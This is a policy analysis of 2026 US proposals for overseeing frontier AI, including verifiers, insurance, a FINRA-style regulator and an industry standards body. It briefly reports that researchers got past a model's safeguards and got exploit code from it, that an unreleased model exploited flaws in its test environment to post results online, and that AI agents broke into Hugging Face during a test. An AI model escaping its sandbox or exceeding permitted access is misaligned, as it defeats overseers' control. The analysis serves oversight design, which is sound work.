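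Under the bill, the IVOs would examine developers and report to the government, but government officials would issue emergency orders and bring enforcement cases. This should make the bill easier to defend in court than the horse racing law, because a developer would have less reason to claim that a private company was punishing it.

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act with four colleagues on July 23, 2026. Obernolte's office says in *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026) that the bill would replace "a patchwork of state regulations" with one national standard. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) shows it still in committee. If Congress doesn't pass it before the session ends in early January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

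Some states have gone further than California. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection reports that Illinois legislators passed a bill in May requiring annual audits of large frontier developers, and that the governor indicated he would sign it. Connecticut has enacted a pilot program that lets its consumer protection department approve up to five IVOs. According to LawAI, certificates from these IVOs will help companies in court but won't fully protect them. LawAI also writes that California's SB 813 failed, but only the bill's liability shield failed.

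### Do competing inspectors become lenient?

In most of these schemes, the developer chooses and pays the organization that inspects it. The California Senate Judiciary Committee warned that organizations competing for this business could cause a "race to the bottom" in standards. The committee offered no evidence, but there is some from other industries.

Environmental audits in the Indian state of Gujarat worked the same way. Factories hired and paid private auditors to measure their pollution and report it to the state regulator. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues ran a two-year experiment on this system, described in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013). They randomly divided 473 factories into two groups, one of which went on choosing and paying its auditors. For the other, the researchers assigned auditors at random and paid them a fixed fee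 from a central pool. Independent technical staff also repeated some measurements, and in the second year auditors earned more if their reports were accurate.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of factories exceeded the limit for particles in their smoke, but independent measurements showed that 59% did. Suspiciously many of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit. Auditors working under the new rules were 80% less likely to falsely report that a factory met a limit. The factories then reduced their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations on average, presumably because they could no longer count on a favorable report.

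Auditors who worked in both groups reported more honestly where the new rules applied, so incompetence was not the old system's problem. The experiment is strong evidence against letting companies choose and pay their inspectors, but it doesn't prove that competition makes the problem worse, because it did not vary the number of auditors.

*Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce and colleagues, 2013) tested that more directly, using 28 million vehicle emissions tests at more than 11,000 garages in New York State. Garages with more competitors nearby passed a larger share of cars, and they were more likely to lose a customer whose car they failed. The study was not an experiment, and drivers in areas with more garages may differ from others in ways it missed. State limits on fees also kept garages from competing freely on price, which may have encouraged them to compete on leniency.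 AI verifiers could compete on fees, but a developer that stands to lose hundreds of millions of dollars from a delayed release is unlikely to choose its verifier to save on the fee.

The evidence on credit ratings is less clear. Companies that issue bonds pay agencies to rate how likely they are to repay. Moody's and Standard & Poor's dominated this business until the late 1990s, when Fitch started to become a serious competitor. *How Did Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?* (Becker and Milbourn, 2011) compared industries in which Fitch gained different shares of the market. Where Fitch had a larger share, the two older agencies gave higher ratings, and their ratings predicted defaults less accurately.

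However, Fitch may have gained more business in industries where ratings would have risen anyway. *Does Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?* (Bae, Kang and Wang, 2015) controlled for unobserved differences between industries and found no link between Fitch's market share and inflated corporate bond ratings.

Competition has also produced a stricter inspector. *Information Effect of Entry into Credit Ratings Market* (Doherty, Kartasheva and Phillips, 2012) found that when Standard & Poor's began rating more insurance companies, in a market AM Best had dominated, it applied stricter standards than AM Best for a similar rating. Strong insurers paid for the second rating because it distinguished them from weaker ones. That distinction was valuable because customers want an insurer that can pay their claims. Drivers in New York, by contrast, gained little from a strict emissions test,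 since most of the harm from their exhaust fell on other people.

AI developers are in both situations. Business customers want reliable, secure models and might pay more for one with a demanding certificate, so competition could raise standards there. But competition would do little to protect people who are not customers.

### When a license is worth keeping

Advocates reply that the government can revoke the licenses of lax verifiers. Fathom argues that the FRONTIER Act holds developers and verifiers to the same public standard while leaving competing verifiers free to improve their methods. The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank that supports the act, likes that the bill uses specialists in the AI industry while the Commerce Department decides who is qualified to verify.

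Revocation is a serious threat only to a verifier with several other clients to lose. Suppose a verifier has *n* clients, each worth the same profit, and discovers that one of them is unsafe. If it says so, that client leaves and the verifier loses one client's profit. If it keeps quiet, there is a chance *q* that the government will find out and revoke its license, which costs it all *n* clients. Keeping quiet is therefore more profitable whenever

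*q* < 1/*n*.

An auditor with 100 clients would need to be more than 99% sure of escaping detection for keeping quiet to pay. But if twelve AI developers split their business evenly among four verifiers, each verifier would have three clients, and keeping quiet would pay if the chance of losing the license was below 33%. With six verifiers, that threshold rises to 50%. A verifier that also worked for banks or hospitals would have more to lose, and so would one that cared about its reputation for other reasons. But with so few developers, adding verifiers makes the incentive problem worse.

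To support SB 813, Fathom cited existing bodies, including the Financial Accounting Standards Board, the National Institute of Standards and Technology and the LEED certificate for green buildings. The first two are poor examples of competing inspectors, because the accounting board writes a single set of standards for American companies and the Institute is a government agency.

### Taking the choice away from developers

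The Gujarat experiment suggests ways to keep several verifiers without letting developers shop around for a lenient one. The government could assign verifiers at random and pay them from a common fund that developers pay into. It could also repeat some of the tests itself and give more work to verifiers whose results hold up. The experiment combined these changes, so its results don't show how much each contributed. The repeat tests seem hard to do without, because a verifier with a guaranteed fee and no fear of being caught could do a careless job.

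Back-checks would be easier for AI than for factories in one respect. A factory's emissions change from day to day, while a developer can save an exact copy of the model the verifier tested. CAISI, the Commerce Department unit that tests frontier models, could later run the same test on that copy. The government would also need to try its own tests, because rerunning a badly designed test would only reproduce the misleading result. A verifier's judgment about whether managers take safety seriously would be harder to repeat.

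Random assignment would also remove one benefit Hadfield and Clark wanted from a market, because developers could no longer reward a private regulator for finding a cheaper method. Verifiers could still compete for licenses and a larger share of the work. But there would be few verifiers to choose from, and the government would need to exclude any with ties to the developer. Some might also lack the expertise to assess a particular model.

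In June 2026, Anthropic published a policy framework that suggests using government money or a common fund to keep evaluators financially independent of any one developer, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. California's SB 813 instead lets an independent verification organization (IVO) take money from the company it assesses, as long as it charges a reasonable market rate and the payment does not depend on the result. These conditions prevent a developer from openly buying a good report, but a developer that dislikes its report can still hire a different IVO the next year.

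### Requiring insurance instead

LawAI proposes replacing verifiers with compulsory liability insurance. A verifier that wrongly approves a model may lose its license, but an insurer that underestimates the risk has to pay the claims, so it has a reason to inspect the developer carefully and charge more if it finds weak safeguards. The nuclear operators' insurer already bases what a plant pays partly on inspection results.

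One objection is that insurers don't know how to price an AI catastrophe. They normally rely on records of past losses, and there are none of this kind. Suppose the law requires $20 billion of coverage. To cover its expected loss, an insurer must charge at least $20 million a year if the annual chance of a catastrophe is one in 1,000, and at least $200 million if it is one in 100. Experts could easily disagree by that much, and a developer would choose the most optimistic insurer. That would be the same race to the bottom, though an insurer that underestimated the risk would at least have to pay the claim.

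Insurers also could not cover the whole loss. If a catastrophe did $500 billion of damage, an insurer with a $20 billion limit would have no financial stake in the other $480 billion. A precaution that cost $50 million a year and halved a one-in-1,000 annual chance of such a catastrophe would save the public an average of $250 million a year. It would save the insurer only $10 million a year, so the insurer would not insist on it.

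Insurers might also refuse to offer coverage. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, many stopped covering terrorism, and in 2002 Congress agreed to share future losses with them. A similar guarantee for AI would make insurance available, but insurers would have less of their own money at risk and so less reason to inspect.

Insurance looks more promising for smaller and more frequent harms, such as cyberattacks that cost tens of millions of dollars, because insurers would soon learn from claims. Insurers could also hire the verifiers themselves. A developer would then have less influence over its verifier, though it could still switch to an insurer that used a more lenient verifier.

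## The 2026 proposals for a federally supervised AI body

In the summer of 2026, Google, the chief executive of its AI lab and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent each backed a single, federally supervised regulator for frontier AI. Two articles by Thomas supply much of the detail their plans left out. By early December neither Congress nor President Trump had created such a body.

### What the government did in June

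On June 2, 2026, Trump signed an executive order inviting developers to submit their most advanced models for a government security review before release. According to Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*, the White House had postponed a May signing ceremony over concerns about American competitiveness. It also cut the review period from the proposed 90 days to 30. Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) reports that the National Security Agency was to run classified tests of the models. The process was voluntary, and the order expressly disclaimed any authority to require a license or advance clearance, according to Alston & Bird's *New Executive Order Promotes AI Innovation While Strengthening Cybersecurity Defenses*.

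Later that month, the government forced Anthropic to withdraw two models anyway. Researchers at Amazon had got past one of the safeguards on its new model, Fable 5. By Anthropic's account, they simply asked the model to read some code and fix its flaws. It found vulnerabilities and in one case wrote code to exploit them. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick put Fable 5 and a related model, Mythos 5, under export controls, which were designed for physical goods. Anthropic argued that less capable rival models could do the same thing, but it had to disable both of its models worldwide. It restored them two weeks later, after a negotiation that it said had no rules or set procedure, according to the South African news site TechCentral.

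OpenAI made significant changes to its Sol model at the government's request before releasing it. Claims Journal reports that both companies called the government's actions excessive.

The heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind wanted a more predictable process. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) found that all three favored outside testing before release and one national system instead of separate state rules, but they disagreed about who should be in charge.

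A new regulator alone would not make the process predictable, because the government would still have its export controls. The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, called them "a standing policy tool" that officials could use against any lab, TechCentral reports. A law creating an AI body would therefore also need to limit when officials could block a model that had passed the body's tests.

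### The plans from Google, Hassabis and Bessent

Google's *A Pragmatic Approach to AI Governance in America* (2026) proposes a Frontier AI Regulatory Organization, or FARO. Any company that developed a frontier model would become a member. FARO could pay market salaries, and its staff could get security clearances.

Each developer would publish its own safety framework and hire an outside firm to check once a year that it was following the framework. The auditors would work from a predefined set of documents, and the developer could address their findings before the report became final. Only FARO would receive the report. Before releasing a major new model, the developer would attest that it had kept to its framework. FARO would not test models itself at first, and audits of the models would begin once it had adopted technical standards.

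A developer with a weak framework could pass the early audits simply by following that framework. The chemical industry's auditors had the same problem. It is also unclear how much of the scheme would be compulsory. The paper compares FARO to bodies with binding rules, but Google's president of global affairs described the audits as "voluntary" when he introduced the paper (Walker (2026), in *Read our white paper on a pragmatic approach to AI governance*).

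Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, published his own plan on July 14 in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*. The standards body he proposes would test models for deception and for dangerous abilities in cyberattacks and biology. Developers would submit models voluntarily "up to 30 days before release". Once the tests had proved "effective and robust", a model would have to pass them before anyone could deploy it in the United States. Hassabis would also encourage developers to vet key staff and spend enough on safety research, according to ITPro's *Google DeepMind boss Demis Hassabis issues call to action on AI safety*. Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026) reports that the body could coordinate an industry-wide slowdown if the dangers grew.

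The chief executive of Microsoft endorsed the plan, and OpenAI's Sam Altman and Elon Musk both called it thoughtful. Yoshua Bengio was more critical. *A FINRA for AI?* (Kahn, 2026) reports that he understood the practical case for starting with a voluntary system but wanted "a clear and precise roadmap" to a compulsory one. Hassabis gives no date for making the system compulsory and does not say who would decide that the tests were good enough, so developers who disliked the results could keep arguing that the tests were inadequate. In the United States, 45 years passed between the law that first allowed the brokers' association and the one that made membership compulsory. Congress could prevent a similar gap by setting a date in the statute and requiring a vote to delay it.

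Until then, a developer that stayed out would lose little. Hassabis hopes companies will want to take part because being tested shows they are at the frontier. But Tom Wheeler, a former chairman of the Federal Communications Commission, points out that international standards bodies in finance worked because countries faced real consequences for ignoring them, TechCentral reports.

A few days after Hassabis published his essay, Bloomberg reported that Bessent had helped write a similar plan, under which the AI regulator would report to the SEC. White House Chief of Staff Susie Wiles was reviewing the plan, and Trump had not yet seen it. Wall Street firms, which worry about AI-assisted cyberattacks, would help AI companies set the standards. According to the version of the story in Claims Journal, it was unclear which tests the regulator would require, how it would be funded and what exactly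 the SEC would do.

The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission has explicit legal authority to oversee the electric grid's self-regulatory organization (SRO), and the FTC has the same authority over horse racing's, so Kahn is wrong to say that the SEC is the only federal agency with such authority. The SEC's authority covers the securities industry, so it would need a new law before it could supervise binding rules for AI developers.

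The table compares these plans with the design that Thomas published at the end of July.

| | Google | Hassabis | Bessent | Thomas |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Who is covered** | Frontier developers, at first defined by 10²⁶ training operations | Any developer whose model reaches the frontier on set benchmarks | Not reported | Developers of models above 10²⁶ operations; foreign firms have no vote |
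| **Board** | Independent and industry directors | Independent majority, with industry, government and open-source members | Not reported | Independent majority; members elect the industry directors |
| **Funding** | The industry | The leading labs | Unclear | A levy on computing providers |
| **Supervisor** | Commerce, Treasury, Energy or another agency | The federal government | SEC | A new Commerce Department agency built from CAISI |
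| **Tests** | Audits of procedures, later of models | Tests before release | Unclear | Tests before release or internal use, plus audits |
| **Sanctions** | Not specified | No US release, once tests are compulsory | Not reported | Extra tests and monitoring from the body; suspensions and large fines from the supervisor |

### Thomas's design

Thomas first proposed an AI regulator modeled on FINRA in April, and Google's paper links to his article. At that point he wanted a new federal agency to recognize the Frontier Model Forum, the developers' existing voluntary group, as the official body. Each member would have paid fees and had a seat on the board. By July he had changed all three features.

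Any organization with a model trained with at least 10²⁶ operations would have to join. The supervisor would control this threshold, because existing members could otherwise set it to suit themselves. The supervisor could also add a company that had clearly arranged its business to stay just below it.

Thomas now wants members to elect the industry directors, because a seat for every firm would make the board too large once independent directors joined it. Elections would also make it harder for one company to push through a rule that mainly hurts its rivals. The founding developers might each get a seat at first, but the law would require elections once membership reached a certain number. Independent directors would outnumber industry directors by two or three. Thomas wants these independent directors to have judgment and experience of challenging management, more like activist investors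 than professors. They would not need to be famous scientists, since staff would draft the rules and run the tests.

He expects a body left to itself to write one set of rules that satisfies the law and then stop. The supervisor could therefore demand a rule on a given subject by a deadline, and write the rule itself if the body's response was inadequate. FERC can make a similar demand but cannot write the rule, which is partly why the grid's winter standard took so long.

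A levy on companies that sell computing power would fund the body, and those companies would pass the cost on to their customers. Thomas expects good AI engineers to cost about $1 million a year each, so a staff of 300 would cost about $300 million a year. If the levy applied to $200 billion of computing a year, for example, a rate of 0.15% would cover that. The law would set a minimum and a maximum rate. A levy gives each developer less influence over the budget than membership fees would, but Google both sells computing power and trains frontier models on its own machines. The law would need to charge companies for computing power they supply to themselves, or those with their own data centers would pay too little.

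Each developer would appoint safety officers. Officers from all the developers would form a committee that could report new dangers directly to the body's board, as a technical committee does for the electric grid. The body could also require anyone who signs off on a safety evaluation to hold a license. Officers could lose their license for signing a false report, but if they resigned rather than sign one, they could still use the license at another developer.

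The body would keep the staff who inspect developers and handle violations separate from those who design the tests.

Foreign developers would have to follow the rules but could not help write them. Cloud companies could offer a foreign closed model only if the body had certified the version used in the United States. For open-weight models, the supervisor would write the rules and keep a register of models that had passed its tests. An American company that offered one to customers would have to declare, under threat of a penalty, that it had not weakened the safeguards or made the model more dangerous. Thomas concedes that this will work better with businesses than with individuals, who can get around a block.

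Compulsory membership would need an act of Congress. Thomas suggests that in the meantime the president could use the Defense Production Act to sponsor a voluntary agreement exempt from antitrust law. Government agencies could then refuse to buy from developers that did not follow the resulting standards. This would give developers a financial reason to take part, but an administration could withdraw the purchasing policy as easily as it introduced it.

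### A model that fails a test

In April, Thomas gave an example of a model that scores too high on a test of biological risk. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an American developer trains a model with 3 × 10²⁶ operations. One of the body's tests has 200 questions about practical problems in growing a pathogen. The model answers 71% correctly, above the 60% threshold.

If a model crosses the threshold, the developer must run more tests with the safeguards switched on, but the model isn't automatically blocked. In these tests, testers posing as amateurs try 100 times to get dangerous instructions and succeed nine times. The rule allows only two successes, so the body refuses to clear the release.

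Thomas wants the staff to settle most disputes by agreeing on a fix. In this case, they offer a retest in three weeks if the developer adds a filter. The developer refuses because it thinks six of the nine answers contained only textbook material. The dispute goes to a formal hearing, and the developer can appeal the decision to the board, the supervisor and a federal court.

If each week of delay costs the developer $50 million, accepting the filter costs $150 million, while a 20-week appeal costs $1 billion even if the developer wins. The developer will probably add the filter even if the body is wrong. Delay would therefore help the regulator, whereas in the Alpine case it helped the broker, whose expulsion was on hold during the appeal. Most developers would never challenge the regulator's decisions in court.

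Thomas sets no deadlines for these appeals. The Cato Institute wants Congress to set deadlines in advance, name one federal court to hear the appeals, and decide whether a developer may release a model with temporary safeguards while it appeals. Releasing a model during an appeal might be reasonable if the dispute were about hacking and the developer limited access to vetted security firms, but it would make little sense for a model that might help someone grow a pathogen.

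If the developer ignored the decision and released the model, the body itself could suspend the model and fine the company under Thomas's April version. By July he had reserved suspensions after release and substantial fines for the supervisor. That arrangement should also be easier to defend in court. Even a refusal to clear a model might need the supervisor's signature under the strictest court rulings.

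### Direct regulation

In a June essay, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued instead for a government agency modeled on the Federal Aviation Administration, with legal power to block unsafe models, according to TechCentral.

OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) also prefers a public agency, but a much weaker one. Congress would make CAISI permanent, fund it properly and let it pay competitive salaries. Once CAISI had enough staff and expertise, the most capable models would have to undergo its evaluation before release. But CAISI could only recommend safeguards, and developers would "remain responsible for deployment decisions". Developers would have to publish CAISI's findings and their responses. If CAISI missed its deadline, the developer could release the model without penalty.

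A developer could therefore comply with OpenAI's plan by publishing a warning from CAISI and still releasing the model. It might lose customers or face lawsuits later, since OpenAI opposes blanket protection from liability. But a developer with $200 million to gain from an early release might accept those risks. Thomas's private body could stop the release, so it would be stricter than OpenAI's government agency.

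OpenAI's proposal covers some dangers that a test before release would miss. Organizations certified by CAISI would periodically examine how developers used powerful models internally and how much AI was speeding up AI research. Google's audits would cover procedures, and Hassabis's tests would apply just before a model's release.

Thomas admits that Congress could in theory give an ordinary agency the advantages of an industry body, including high salaries, independent funding and faster procedures. He doubts that it would, because it has never combined them in one agency. His political judgment is reasonable, but Congress has come closer than he suggests. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, is funded by fees from those banks and sets its own pay scale, although none of its salaries reach $1 million.

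Australia chose direct regulation in November. The government announced its plan on the day it released recommendations from a review of how OpenAI agents had got into an Australian government health website. Piper Alderman lists six proposed duties for frontier companies that want to operate in the country:

- keep models secure throughout development and use;
- identify and manage serious risks;
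- allow independent evaluation;
- report incidents quickly;
- publish a safety framework;
- adapt as the rules change.

The Australian AI Safety Institute would provide technical expertise to a separate regulator that enforced these duties. A parliamentary committee also recommended limiting the use of a company's voluntary reports against it, because companies that fear punishment may keep quiet. The announcement did not mention such limits. INPO uses confidentiality to encourage nuclear operators to be candid, but Australia could limit the use of reports without keeping them secret from the public.

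Developers would have no formal role in writing Australia's rules, so the government would need its own experts to keep the rules up to date. The government would also depend on developers valuing the Australian market enough to comply, since a company could withhold a new model from Australia far more easily than from the United States.

### Who would control the body

Gregory Gondwe, a journalism scholar, objects that AI companies would help pay for FARO, provide much of its expertise and sit on its board. In *Google's AI Governance Plan Draws the Boundaries of What Counts as Harm* (Tech Policy Press, 2026), he also criticizes Google for asking the board to weigh safety against "speed to market in a global race". A regulator with that mandate might treat a developer's release date as a national interest.

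Critics of FINRA say it is already too easy on the firms that fund it. Kahn reports that a former head of FINRA's enforcement department thinks some large brokers find an occasional fine cheaper than compliance. SLCG Economic Consulting, which works for securities litigation firms, looked at the first year in which FINRA could label a high-risk broker "restricted". It identified at least 13 firms that deserved the label, but FINRA had not given it to any.

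*The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, an article by Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy for the Council on Foreign Relations, compares industry funding to the credit-rating system, in which companies pay for their own ratings. As a remedy, it proposes that people who receive no money from AI companies define what counts as safe, while the companies pay for shared testing tools and independent organizations such as the research institute RAND evaluate the models.

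This would make it harder for developers to weaken standards, but the body would still need funding. If Congress provided it, developers could lobby for a smaller budget. Thomas's levy has some of the same benefits, because the law would fix the range of possible rates and no company could withhold its share. The levy wouldn't satisfy Nguyen and colleagues, since the money would still come from the industry.

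His rule for choosing independent directors is a bigger weakness. A candidate would need a majority of both the industry directors and the sitting independent directors. On a board with five industry directors and eight independent ones, three industry directors could therefore block a candidate whom all eight independent directors supported. Developers could not choose the independent directors alone, but over several rounds they could exclude everyone they considered too strict. The rule could instead require a majority of the independent directors and only one or two industry votes, which would still exclude candidates whom the whole industry distrusted.

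Thomas answers the general worry about capture by arguing that developers want regulators to scrutinize their rivals, because any rule burdens some companies more than others and somebody always gains from enforcing it. That is probably true of a rule about open weights. It is less likely to be true of a testing period that delays every company by a month. The Nasdaq dealers, for example, kept up a practice that suited them all.

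His stronger answer is that the supervisor could enforce the rules itself and penalize the body for failing to enforce them. The economic model of brokers and their SRO supports this, if the supervisor is competent and knows what the body is doing. Enforcement by the supervisor would also partly address the concern of Graham Steele of the Roosevelt Institute about relying on an SRO alone.

Gondwe proposes further safeguards: a majority of public-interest directors, funding required by law, public summaries of audits, and limits on people moving between the body and the companies. Public summaries would improve on Google's confidential reports by letting outsiders see which developers kept failing. Joseph Hoefer suggests in the Washington Examiner's *Trump's FINRA for AI sounds odd* (2026) that the law should expire after five years, so that the body has to prove its worth. This would give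 Congress a regular chance to fix a captured body, but developers could also use the expiry to get rid of a strict one.

### Smaller, open and foreign developers

All the detailed plans exempt ordinary startups and academic researchers. In July 2026 only a handful of models on the market exceeded the threshold of 10²⁶ operations, according to Thomas. Google and Thomas would both replace that threshold with a test of what a model can do. A capability test would be fairer in principle, though a small developer might not know whether it was covered until it had finished training.

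Open-weight developers have more to worry about, because they might be unable to meet a rule that requires safeguards to survive tampering. Hassabis would apply the same tests to open and closed models but give the open-source community representation on the board. Thomas would have the supervisor write the rules for open models so that closed competitors can't. His arrangement is better at preventing unfair rules, but it leaves open-weight developers without a representative on the board. The supervisor could at least consult them formally.

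The cost of testing would fall partly on companies that use open models. Suppose testing one model costs $2 million and 40 American cloud companies want to offer it. If each company tested it separately, they would pay $80 million in total. With a public register, one test would be enough. The register also matters for competition, because without it a small cloud company might offer only models whose developers had paid for the tests.

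Foreign governments may see the body as a way to impose American rules on them. Google hopes that other countries will accept FARO's decisions without repeating its tests. Gondwe warns that countries relying on tests they had no say in might miss what those tests overlook, such as how a model behaves in local languages. Nguyen and colleagues would reserve seats for allied governments and public-interest groups. Those seats could help with standards, but the US government would be unlikely to let foreign representatives see classified results about American developers' models.

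Gondwe also objects to treating cyberattacks and biological weapons as the only harms that need a new regulator. Google would leave discrimination, job losses and most other harms to existing laws. Those laws may well be inadequate, but a body of specialists in pathogens and computer security would be poorly suited to fixing them.

### How much the tests can show

Nguyen and colleagues write that there is "no settled science of frontier assessment". Models soon score near the maximum on many tests, published results often leave out the margin of error, and a certificate can be out of date as soon as the developer changes the model.

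The margin of error can be large. The rule in the earlier example allowed two dangerous answers in 100 attempts, so a model that gave such answers 4% of the time, twice the permitted rate, would still have about a 23% chance of passing. If testers made 1,000 attempts and allowed 20 dangerous answers, the same model's chance of passing would be well under 1%. Automated testing makes large samples practical, so a body could solve this part of the problem fairly easily.

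It is harder to know whether testers are looking for the right thing. In July OpenAI reported that an unreleased model had got around its restrictions in ways that existing evaluations had not covered. Kahn describes one case in which the model spent an hour finding and exploiting flaws in its closed test environment so it could post a result online. OpenAI found this during internal use. A body that tested models only in the 30 days before release would have learned of it too late, so Thomas has good reason to include internal models.

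Nguyen and colleagues would certify a developer's procedures and continuous monitoring instead of one version of a model. They also want the body to admit that its early results are provisional. Both suggestions are sensible, but checking procedures has worked poorly when the procedures were vague. The body could require specific ones, such as testing every major update and reporting any escape from a test environment within 24 hours. An inspector can tell whether a developer has done these things even if nobody knows exactly how dangerous the model is.

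Developers already use uncertain tests to decide what to release, so the uncertainty is not a good reason to wait. It does affect how much should depend on a single result. A bad score could reasonably trigger more testing automatically, while people who can examine the details decide whether to block the release.

### A supervisor that can judge the results

Thomas finds fault with every candidate for supervisor. The SEC knows how to oversee an SRO, but it lacks the expertise to judge whether a model could help make a weapon and the facilities for classified work. The Treasury has little relevant technical expertise. The Energy Department has no regulatory culture, and a new independent agency could take years to set up. He settles on CAISI, which already tests models. Its evaluation team would leave the standards institute that houses it and become a regulator within the Commerce Department.

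CAISI was in some disorder when he made this proposal. Its director resigned in July after about three months. Kahn reports that the administration had replaced its original choice for director because he had once worked for Anthropic. CAISI had also reportedly lost influence in disputes over which agency should lead on AI. A supervisor that can't hire people who have worked at a frontier lab will struggle to find enough experts.

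One of the main arguments for an industry body is that the government can't afford the experts. This argument is weaker if the supervisor has to pay for experts too. Thomas's best reply would be that the supervisor needs only enough people to check a sample of the body's work. If the body had 300 staff, the supervisor might need only 50.

The test results would also be sensitive. Nguyen and colleagues note that no FINRA examination has ever produced a national security secret, whereas an AI body with early access to every leading model would be a prime target for spies. They recommend deciding before the first tests which findings should be public, which only the developer should see and which the government should classify. Otherwise the government might gradually classify more of them, and outsiders could not judge whether the body was doing its job.

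The Cato Institute proposes several specialized private bodies rather than a single supervisor. One for cybersecurity might answer to the federal cybersecurity agency, and another for biology to the health department. CAISI would set minimum standards for all of them and decide which models they covered. Private experts would develop and run tests. Only a government agency could punish a developer or block a model, though a private body could do so if an agency quickly reviewed its decision.

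This would put each test under an agency that understands the subject. It might work well for biology, where the health department already has experts, but no existing agency specializes in models that deceive their developers or escape from test environments. A general-purpose model would also need clearance from several bodies, and one slow body could delay its release.

Cato also wants competing evaluators within each field, which brings back the risk that developers will look for a lenient one. Cato acknowledges this risk and relies on CAISI's minimum standards to prevent it. The emissions tests in New York and Gujarat also had official limits, but inspectors still passed cars and factories that should have failed. Cato's proposal to separate testing from punishment is more persuasive, and a single industry body could adopt it.

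### The state of the law in December 2026

The administration drafted an executive order calling for an AI self-regulatory organization (SRO) and circulated it internally, but the effort stalled, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Executive Order for New AI Regulator Stalls*. Trump signed a different order on September 29, which mostly tells federal agencies to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence". Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026) explains that this order puts no duties on companies. It also gave the president's science adviser until late November to propose a new legal definition. If Congress adopted that definition, it could affect which companies later laws cover.

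The same day, six companies signed a voluntary accord with the White House. The accord does not create a regulator. Sputnik's *US Tech Companies to Introduce AI Oversight Standards by 2027* (2026) reports that officials met the companies again on December 3 to agree on deadlines for internal controls and outside audits.

The leading bill in Congress, the FRONTIER Act, would license several private verifiers instead of one industry body. Its sponsors were rewriting it in November. As introduced, the bill would bar states from imposing new duties on developers for risk transparency, outside audits and incident reports. Representative Lori Trahan's outline of November 19 would instead let states keep any law that protected the public better than the federal one, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

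That change could make it harder to reach a deal on any federal regulator. In April Thomas thought a deal was possible because developers would accept binding rules in return for relief from state laws, and safety advocates would give up some state laws to get those rules. If states could still go further than Congress, developers would have less reason to agree. OpenAI, for example, wants federal rules to replace state laws on the same risks. Safety advocates may be unwilling to give up existing laws in California and other states in exchange for a federal body that does not yet exist.

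## The body planned by Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, and the White House Accord

American AI companies are setting up two arrangements without waiting for Congress. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning their own standards body, and six companies have signed an accord with President Trump in which each promises to control and audit its own models. No statute backs either arrangement, so antitrust law applies in full to whatever the companies agree on, and nobody has clear authority to punish a company that breaks its commitments.

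### What the Frontier Model Forum cannot do

Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft founded the Frontier Model Forum, the developers' existing voluntary body, in 2023. Its website lists a safety research fund, an information-sharing program and workstreams on biology, cyberattacks, nuclear risks, security and safety frameworks.

The Forum helps developers learn from each other, but it cannot make a company join or stay. It also could not settle whether Google's "preview" of Gemini 2.5 Pro had broken the Seoul commitments, even though Google was one of its founders.

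### Why the three companies went ahead alone

In September 2026, The Information reported that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic planned a stronger organization, tentatively called the Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA). They had first wanted a body with federal oversight. That plan stalled when a draft executive order did not win enough support inside the administration, according to Stan's *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (2026).

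*报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, a Chinese summary by 李 of The Information's report, blames public opposition from Meta's Mark Zuckerberg and Nvidia's Jensen Huang. It adds that the White House then told the three companies to agree on industry standards before the government got more involved. Both explanations could be true, because officials may have backed away in response to the two executives' objections. Zuckerberg and Huang may have stopped the government from creating a licensed body, which is more than British publishers could do by refusing to join one.

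Little of this is on the record. An OpenAI spokesperson confirmed to CNBC in mid-September that the company was in talks with Google and Anthropic about a coordinated safety framework, according to ETV Bharat's *Google, OpenAI And Anthropic May Launch AI Safety Body By Early 2027* (2026). Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind publicly repeated his July proposal for an industry-wide standards body. SAFA's name, planned functions and launch date all come from The Information's unnamed sources. The talks are well established, but the details may change.

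It is also unclear whether SAFA existed by early December. The companies had hoped to launch it by the end of the year or early in 2027. In October, an aggregator claimed that they already had, but this is unconfirmed. On December 3, the companies that had signed the accord with Trump agreed to coordinate through the Frontier Model Forum, according to the Brazilian site TNOnline's *EUA*. They may have chosen the Forum because SAFA was not ready, or only because Meta and Nvidia did not want to work through a body run by their rivals.

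### What SAFA would do

According to 李, SAFA would support outside testing of models before deployment, write rules for reporting safety and security incidents, and set qualifications for independent auditors. It would also specify how developers should carry out their existing safety commitments.

That last task could make the existing promises much easier to check. For example, a SAFA standard might define "deployment" as giving anyone outside the company access to a model, including in a preview, and require a model card on the same day. With that standard, an auditor could have settled the Gemini dispute quickly. In the example from the beginning, vague wording quadrupled the penalty needed to deter a violation. Clear standards would bring it back to $500 million, but someone would still have to impose the penalty.

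Common rules on reporting incidents would also be useful. In July, during a security test, a group of OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share models and code. If a rule required a developer to tell the others within a day how such an escape had happened, the others could check their own test environments for the same flaw. Nuclear operators share reports of equipment failures through INPO for this reason.

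The working group has not decided whether SAFA should run tests itself. CAISI already does some testing, but members of the group doubt that it has the resources to keep up with increasingly complex models. Some want SAFA to supplement CAISI's tests, which would be better than replacing them because the government still needs to be able to check the industry's results. SAFA would also have to reassure each developer that its unreleased models were safe from the other founding companies, which would be easier if outside laboratories did the testing.

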